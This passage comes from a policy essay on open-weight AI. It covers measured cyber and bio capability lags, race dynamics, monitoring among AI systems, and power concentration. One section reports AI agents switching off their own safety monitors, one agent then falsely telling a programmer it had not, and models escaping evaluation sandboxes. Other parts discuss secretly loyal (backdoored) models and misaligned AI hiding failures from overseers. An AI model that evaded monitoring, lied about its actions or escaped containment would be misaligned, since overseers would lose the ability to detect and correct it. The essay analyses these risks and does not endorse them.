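| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model did no better than V4.1-Flash on this measure, but it solved almost two and a half times as many tasks as the model Moonshot itself had published three months earlier. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only a small part of the improvement, probably because a model that is good at programming in general is also good at breaking programs.

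The accumulation argument is hard to apply to one release. If DeepSeek has already published a stronger hacking model, Moonshot prevents very little harm by withholding its own. Withholding models prevents more harm if several developers do it together, so the argument is more useful to a government setting rules than to a single company deciding what to publish.

### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

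When only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders have time to prepare. They can use those models to find and repair flaws while the developers watch for abuse. The capability lag between closed and open models roughly measures this time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

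AISI tested the models on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, working out what a finished program does, or breaking weak encryption. The testers considered 18 tasks suitable for a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner, and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

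AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. So V4-Pro's lag on this test was probably more than seven months, and AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI's internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

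The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Those extra attempts help only if failures carry no penalty, and in a real company a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

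AISI acknowledges that the simulated network had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for triggering alerts, so success there doesn't imply success against a well-protected company. AISI had only a few such networks and regards them as weaker evidence about the lag than the narrow tasks. When a model got stuck, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had trouble sticking to a long plan. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also cautions that the results apply only to cyber abilities, and that open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made that spring.

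Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but did not close it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it a few days before Moonshot published the weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. One success is too few to estimate a rate with confidence, but if K3's true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who could try ten times without being caught would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

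K3 did worse at developing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. UK AISI and CAISI tested the models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best US models gained the ability to run any code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on but did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

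The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. If K3 was trained on Fable's answers, as the White House alleged, those answers would have contained little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. In that case, safeguards on closed models also slow proliferation by keeping dangerous material out of the answers that rivals copy. This is only a hypothesis, and any such protection was brief.

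By December, an open model had reached the level of the June frontier on three new simulated networks with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). At least on these tests, open models had repeated the spring's large jumps after all. AISI thinks the lag between open models and the frontier has stayed broadly the same since July, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

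| Measurement | Open model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests, 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, three new networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5 in June to open weights in November |

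In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index of cyber ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and put the open-weight model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months since January 2026. Open models may therefore be somewhat further behind in hacking than in general ability.

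The lag can shrink without open models catching up in ability, because closed models have been improving faster. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. With a doubling time of eight months, a lag of six to ten months means that closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On this rough calculation, open models did not gain on closed ones. Defenders still lost time, because they need a certain number of months to repair their systems however fast AI improves.

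Closed models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with better security and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra was available by October 2026, so if open models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match it by about May 2027.

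### What is known about biological weapons

The risk of biological misuse is harder to test than the risk of hacking. Researchers can test a model's hacking on a simulated network, but they can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they use written questions and harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the relevant information. They also suspected that information was not the main obstacle to an attack.

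Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This was more realistic than testing the original model, because refusals would not stop such an attacker. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

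The study is good evidence about one model in the summer of 2025. OpenAI was judging its own product, and later attackers might have better training methods and tools. The comparison with other open models also has the weakness described in the accumulation argument, because each slight increase over the last release can seem acceptable even as the increases add up. Still, the method provides the kind of evidence of added risk that Kapoor and colleagues called for, and other developers could repeat it before each release.

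The best evidence from testing people rather than models comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic code. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

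This result counts against the idea that a chatbot could have enabled an ordinary person to make a weapon in 2025. But only about nine people across the whole trial completed the core tasks, too few to detect a moderate effect. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate was that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial also used models from the summer of 2025, and participants had no help from an expert.

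Evaluations of stronger models have been less reassuring, though they mostly measure what a model knows rather than what a novice achieves with it. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic later treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026, as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel ones. These judgements do not replace another laboratory trial, and being unable to rule out a danger does not demonstrate that it exists.

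All of these are closed models whose developers can add filters. CAISI found that the open GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models. If open models trail closed ones in biology by about as many months as in cyber, abilities that worried companies in 2025 are probably already available without dependable safeguards. But AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, and biology has no comparable series of measurements.

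### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The signatories of the July 2026 letter expected that wider access would help defenders, while Amodei thought it was at least as likely to favour attackers. Neither can be right about every kind of misuse, because defenders in different fields need different things.

A better image generator does almost nothing to help the victims of sexual images made without consent. Their main protection is to have websites remove the pictures, and open weights don't help with that. An open model adds less danger in the case of fraudulent emails because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, existing filters catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote them.

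The letter's case is strongest in software security. Defenders can run a model on their own code to find and repair flaws before an attack. A software company can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, and no attacker can use a flaw once it is repaired. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations do this, including those with older systems that get little attention. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions that the networking company Cisco has released open models made specifically to find flaws in code.

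Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in its defence in July supports the same argument. Its co-founder Clem Delangue thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who heads the safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated and says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. There may be no one left to write a patch for an old hospital scanner, or the scanner may have to keep running while staff test one. For such a system, a model that finds flaws helps attackers more than defenders, however widely the model is available.

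The timing of a release also matters. If a closed model is the first to find a new kind of flaw, its developer can give selected defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Publishing equally capable weights ends the head start but gives the same tool to defenders whom no company selected. Publishing makes most sense after the most important software has been repaired, and the lag of four to seven months may be too short for that. Large software companies can do a lot in that time, but small firms and public services often can't, and they are also the least likely to have had early access.

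In biology, equal access to a model does much less to make attackers and defenders equal. To show how far a defence could lag behind a weaponized virus, Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists had the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first vaccines that December. Many countries then waited much longer for enough doses. A model may shorten the design stage, but defenders who have the same model as the attacker still have to test a vaccine on people, manufacture it and give it to each person.

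Attackers face physical obstacles too, as the low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial show. Someone who follows good instructions can still fail for lack of skill, equipment or patience. Defenders also have measures that work without a vaccine, such as masks, early detection of outbreaks, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. The asymmetry Amodei describes is therefore strongest if models become good enough to make up for an attacker's lack of laboratory skill. The trial did not find that the models of 2025 could do this.

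The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 did it in 2025. These estimates are informed guesses about an event with hardly any precedent, so the fivefold increase is more informative than either figure.

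With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the specialists' estimate fell back to 0.4%. Screening would still work if an equally capable model had open weights, because an attacker would still need to buy the DNA. But safeguards on closed models would do little to stop someone who could download the open one.

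## Does wide diffusion make it harder to keep misaligned AI under control?

People can lose control of an AI model even when no one intends harm. For example, a shipping company might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it to cut costs and let it manage the firm's accounts for weeks at a time. If the fine-tuning teaches the model to hide failures from the people who check its work, serious harm could follow. Measures against misuse, such as vetting customers, would not stop this company.

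If a weak model is misaligned, someone eventually notices and switches it off. The greater worry is future systems that plan, hack and do research better than people, and might resist being switched off. Diffusion could add to this danger by letting more organizations run such a system, each with its own training and precautions, and by helping more of them build the next one. Publishing weights directly increases the number of operators, but it does less to increase the number of frontier developers, who still need enormous amounts of compute.

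### One mistake among many actors

Suppose each of N actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe by mistake. The chance that none does is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 5%, that is about 23% for five actors and 64% for twenty.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies this formula to people who all want the common good but sometimes misjudge whether a step would serve it. The person who most overestimates the benefits goes ahead, and everyone lives with the result. In one of the paper's examples, many people could have brought European rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

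The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but companies running identical weights share any hidden flaw in the model. If errors were perfectly shared, the chance of a failure would stay at 5% however many companies there were, though a failure would affect all of them. Fine-tuning makes the companies' errors more independent. An early accident that does limited damage may also make other developers more careful.

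Actors also differ in how careful they are. If nineteen developers each had a 1% chance of making a fatal error and a twentieth had a 50% chance, the chance of at least one fatal error would be 59%, compared with 17% without the twentieth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot keep them from such people.

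The most questionable assumption is that a single actor's mistake would be enough. That might be true of a system that could outwit everyone else, but other people can usually contain the mistakes of present models. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their advice to defer to the group.

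### Does a crowded race make developers less careful?

Competition might also raise p itself. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

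A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, so a team has a strong reason to take risks. Skill usually decides the race unless μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is small enough for a team to overtake a more skilful rival by cutting corners.

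When teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. Each team is less careful when there are more teams, because a careful team is then less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking a risk. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | Importance of skill (μ) | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
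|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's skill | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 5 | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 5 | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win as the number of teams grows. Open weights make this exception less likely to apply, since anyone can test a rival's published model. However, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could reduce enmity between teams, and less enmity lowers the risk in every version of their model.

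In two economic models from 2026, adding developers also raises the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Merging firms or adding a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances, so a public laboratory of the kind Konwinski wants might reduce the risk if it didn't join the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

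These models apply to open weights only to the extent that releases help more developers compete at the frontier. None of them covers people who merely download a finished AI system.

### Openness and the option to pause

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if AI developers published their code and ideas as they went along. He expected the race between them to be closer in its final stage, because they would differ mainly in computing power and data. This would make it less likely that a small group could keep the benefits of AI for itself, but it would also take away the leader's freedom to slow down.

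Bostrom gives the example of a finished system that needs another six months of work to make it safe. A developer with a long lead can do that work, but one with a close rival may lose its lead to someone less careful if it does. The same applies to a safety measure that makes a system a hundred times slower. Bostrom thought openness might do little harm while dangerous AI was still far off, so a project could start open and close later. However, a developer that plans to close can't credibly promise to share the most powerful systems, and that promise is one of the main attractions of openness.

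Open models lag behind closed ones in hacking by a measured four to seven months, which is close to Bostrom's six. If the leading closed developers paused for six months to do safety work and open developers carried on at the same speed, a seven-month lag would leave the leaders one month ahead when the pause ended. With a four-month lag, open models would catch up two months before the safety work was finished. This comparison is rough, because the lag in hacking may differ from the lag in general ability, and open developers might slow down if the leaders stopped producing new models for them to learn from.

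Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that proliferation makes a coordinated pause harder. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to escape human control by default, and they want governments to be able to halt dangerous development worldwide. They also worry about the spread of models that aren't dangerous themselves but can help with AI research, because it lets more groups work at the frontier, and more of them then have to agree to stop. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of honouring a pause, the chance that all of them would honour it would be 59% with five developers but only 12% with twenty.

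This argument is weaker while frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips, because governments can monitor large data centres more easily than downloads. Barnett and Scher themselves consider chip controls a way to enforce a long halt. The argument becomes much stronger if downloaded models learn to improve AI with little compute. A halt on training also wouldn't remove the copies already in use.

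A short lag may also make the leader less willing to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states. A clear frontrunner that fears catastrophe may stop, but states that are nearly level race because each fears the other's advantage more than catastrophe. Having few developers doesn't guarantee restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models only two firms and finds that they race when the danger is low. When the danger is intermediate, either racing or slowing down together can be stable.

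In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn that a contest between a few states would push them to build superhuman AI before they could control it. They think states would prefer mutual restraint if they could verify that others were complying. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted the tools for this kind of coordinated slowdown. Openness could help verification by showing how capable a developer's systems are, but only if the developer publishes its best ones.

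Gan concludes almost the opposite of Bostrom about full openness. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by working faster, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. Labs would then choose the same pace as they would under a common rule. In Gan's example, the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses top experts in every field would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

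Bostrom expects some developer to take advantage of a close race, but in Gan's model no developer gains by doing so. Gan acknowledges that this result weakens if labs publish late or keep some research private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals. Today's open-weight releases, such as Kimi K3, don't meet Gan's conditions. They help followers catch up, but a lab can still gain by getting ahead in secret, so Bostrom's analysis fits them better.

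### Do outside researchers need the weights?

Openness may also help people learn how to align AI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it, and repeat one another's experiments without asking a company's permission.

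Bostrom gives two reasons why outsiders might help safety more than they help capability. Safety is harder to test than performance, so developers can more easily fool themselves about it, which makes an outside view more useful for safety. Outsiders may also care more about the public benefit of safety, because they don't profit from making the product stronger. But he also points out that people who can work on making a model safer can also work on making it more powerful.

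The case for publishing models is strong when people can still contain them. Researchers can find a flaw in an open model and use what they learn to build a better one. The case is less convincing for systems much more capable than people, even though they would need the most study. Lessons from weaker models may not carry over, and every laboratory that downloaded such a system would have to contain it. If one laboratory discovered that the system was dangerous, the others would still have their copies. Giving outside researchers deep access to these systems on secure machines would keep much of the scientific benefit of publishing them.

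### Can AI systems keep one another in check?

Some decentralizers hope that having many AI systems would prevent any one from doing great damage. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2015 that giving AI to as many people as possible was the best defence against its misuse, because no small group would then have overwhelming power. Bostrom considers a version of this idea for misaligned AI. If one system escaped human control, others of similar ability that had not escaped might hold it back.

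Using AI systems to monitor other AI works best if the monitors fail for different reasons. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same action only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but if they share the same blind spot, all three will miss it 20% of the time. Independence favors decentralization here, although it supported the restrictors' argument about many actors. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 23%, while the chance that all five do is about one in three million. Which figure matters depends on whether one misaligned system could defeat four aligned ones.

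Bostrom doubts that systems from different laboratories would be so independent. Open development makes it easier for laboratories to use the same code, so their systems may share a flaw. Many open models are adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen, which gives this worry some support. A single developer could also build several systems to watch one another and keep their abilities balanced, although they might be more alike than systems from separate companies.

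Bostrom's deeper objection is that AI systems far more capable than people can restrain one another without protecting humans. He observes that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. He considers a more hopeful possibility in which AIs with different goals compete for human customers as companies do. But that would require a state strong enough to enforce the law on them, and he is unsure how long such a balance would last. Checks between systems could still be useful when the systems are less capable and people can judge which one is telling the truth.

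The July letter's warning that closed models create single points of failure applies to alignment too. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testing found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. The mistake reached customers through a service they didn't control, but OpenAI could also correct it by restoring an earlier version. OpenAI couldn't do this for downloaded copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month.

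If a widely used open model had a similar flaw, users who hadn't installed the faulty version would be safe, but everyone else would have to replace it themselves. A shared flaw would be far worse in a system much more capable than people, because every copy might work against its users at once, and there might be no equally capable system without the flaw to help stop them. Variety among models would then be valuable, but wide release provides it only if developers build different ones, since companies that host the same model share its flaws.

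### Escapes and disabled monitors at closed laboratories

Closed weights don't guarantee that a developer can contain its own AI. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes another failure that summer at Irregular, a company that tests AI models. A configuration error left supposedly isolated evaluations connected to the internet, and a model broke into a real website.

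Two more incidents at OpenAI followed in October, both during internal programming work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts. Three days later, one running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor and then told a programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

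OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for these incidents and could not tell whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. It did not consider the October cases its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The incidents are still evidence against assuming that a model is under control because its weights are private. As with misuse, comparable failures of open models could easily go unreported, so the published cases can't show whether open or closed models fail more often.

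Central control did make it easier to respond. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and notified the people concerned, and OpenAI promised to review how outside companies run its riskier tests. After the October incidents, OpenAI began assessing the wider risks and planned stricter safety requirements, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reports. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can correct every copy or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. A firm running downloaded weights could shut down its own copy and warn others, but it could not make them shut down theirs.

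These powers help only if people discover the problem while they can still act. In October, OpenAI found out what its agents had done even though one of them had denied it. A more capable system might hide its actions better, or copy its weights to machines outside the company before anyone tried to withdraw it. The company would then face much the same problem as if it had published the weights itself.

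## How dangerous is it to leave the strongest AI with a few companies and governments?

An AI system that always obeys can still do great harm, depending on whom it obeys. Many decentralizers worry more about political power than about what AI companies charge. A president, general or chief executive who controlled the strongest AI might use it to take over a country or stay in office permanently.

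### Why rulers have needed other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for this fear in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that nobody can seize or run a state alone. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries, and engineers have to keep the power and telephones working, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

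AI that could do all these jobs would remove the need for cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main ways a small group could then take power.

The first is open loyalty, in which a head of state or a commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only him. This need not look like a plot, because each purchase of drones or office software can be justified by its cost. The danger becomes plain only when the leader gives an illegal order and nobody in the chain of command can refuse it.

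Another route is secret loyalty, where the people who build a system train it to serve them while it appears to serve the customer. Such a system might pass an army's security tests, go into thousands of weapons and later turn them on the government. If AI does most of the work of building its successors, a secret loyalty could also pass from one generation to the next, with few people able to notice.

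The third route is exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. A few people in a company or government could use it to build up their power until they can attempt a coup. With enough compute, one executive could have AI do the work of a huge expert staff, without the risk that employees would resign or talk to a journalist.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise a similar worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, which would let a company at the frontier build an automated army from scratch. They calculate that an insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. A leading company or country could also entrench itself legally by buying up scarce minerals, filing huge numbers of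 patents or shaping regulation before others caught up. A regime that relied on AI could last much longer than one that relied on people, because human supporters age and change their minds, while a dictator could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing the regime's AI workforce with copies of it.

These are forecasts. No army can yet fight without people, and fully automating one would require AI that could also replace the technicians who maintain the machines. But even partial automation would weaken the check that comes from rulers needing many people's cooperation, because it is easier to secure the loyalty of 10,000 people than of a million.

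### Who controlled access in 2026

In 2026 the US government gained a great deal of control over who could use the strongest American models, though nothing that happened resembled a coup. On 12 June a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The letter to Anthropic included no details of the security concern. The administration's stated reason was that hostile actors might get past the models' safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

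Anthropic tested the technique that had prompted the order and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which a US order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people while doing very little to limit what attackers could do.

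The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the most likely legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

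Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. In February the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. No public evidence shows whether the two disputes were connected. Either way, Anthropic's refusal was a corporate version of the soldier's refusal, and the government still had another supplier. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

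OpenAI then came under the same pressure. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the restriction. The administration approved a general launch in early July. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized mandatory licensing.

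Later in July, CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was deciding which companies could use new frontier models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* explains that the labs had previously chosen the members of their early-access programmes themselves, but now needed government approval for their lists. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House was doing this through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

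That may be legally true, and CNBC's sources were anonymous. But OpenAI had already said publicly that it was limiting a launch at the government's request. Every lab had also just seen Anthropic lose its main product overnight, and companies find it hard to refuse a request from officials who can cause such a loss.

Outsiders can't check how the government uses this influence. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would see the details of the August framework for testing models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies access to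 models before the public.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of Trump, suggests that a president could abuse such a system by secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. The think tank offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. What happened in June could reassure someone who mainly fears AI companies, since a government was able to overrule one of the most powerful of them within hours, but that same power would worry someone who fears governments.

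### The dissident's laptop and the secret model

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, is in the second group. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, he imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI assistant to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers. Her government can ask the company for them, and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal them. Gladstein points out that to stay in business in certain countries, AI companies comply with some government requests, and that their transparency reports record this. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian rule don't have.

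Activists Gladstein has worked with have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down. He points out that if an activist runs an open-weight model on her own computer, no company holds a record of what she asked. The safeguards on closed models can leave records that a government could demand. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

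Gladstein overstates the privacy of a local model when he writes that it leaves "no fear of any information being leaked". Police can seize a laptop or infect it with spyware, and an assistant that searches the web or sends messages leaves traces elsewhere. He concedes that local AI is at an early stage. Small models run on phones but are too weak for the personal agents that activists need, and stronger ones need expensive machines. Activists also depend on companies continuing to publish good models. Gladstein reports that when Jensen Huang briefly resigned as head of Nvidia, people in the industry feared that American support for open weights would decline.

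Running AI on a private laptop does little against the danger that Amodei stressed in his July post on Anthropic's website, that an authoritarian state could secretly train a model for military drones and surveillance. Publishing other models' weights would not prevent or reveal this. It could even help the state. Researchers linked to the Chinese military, for example, adapted an early Llama model. And when a government downloads a model, no supplier can refuse to let it use the model for surveillance.

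The two arguments apply to different kinds of regime. While a ruler still depends on human police, an opposition that can organize privately may persuade some of them not to shoot. A local AI assistant could help that opposition considerably, but it would be far less useful against a security force made up of machines.

Amodei proposes chip controls because he thinks China cannot train more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If the controls worked, the strongest AI would remain with American companies and the US government, which Katzke and Futerman also consider dangerous. They argue that a superintelligent system able to defeat rival armies would also give whoever controlled it more power at home than democratic institutions could contain. A race would make this worse, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without public debate. Katzke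 and Futerman adopt the premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage because they are criticizing people who want to race for it. If the advantage were smaller, the domestic danger would probably be smaller too.

### The same weights on different machines

Publishing the strongest model would give everyone the same file, but political power also depends on how many copies each group can run. Suppose a civic group has 100 chips and a government has 100,000, about as many as one of the EU's larger planned gigafactories would have. If each chip can run ten copies at once, the civic group can run 1,000 copies and the government can run a million.

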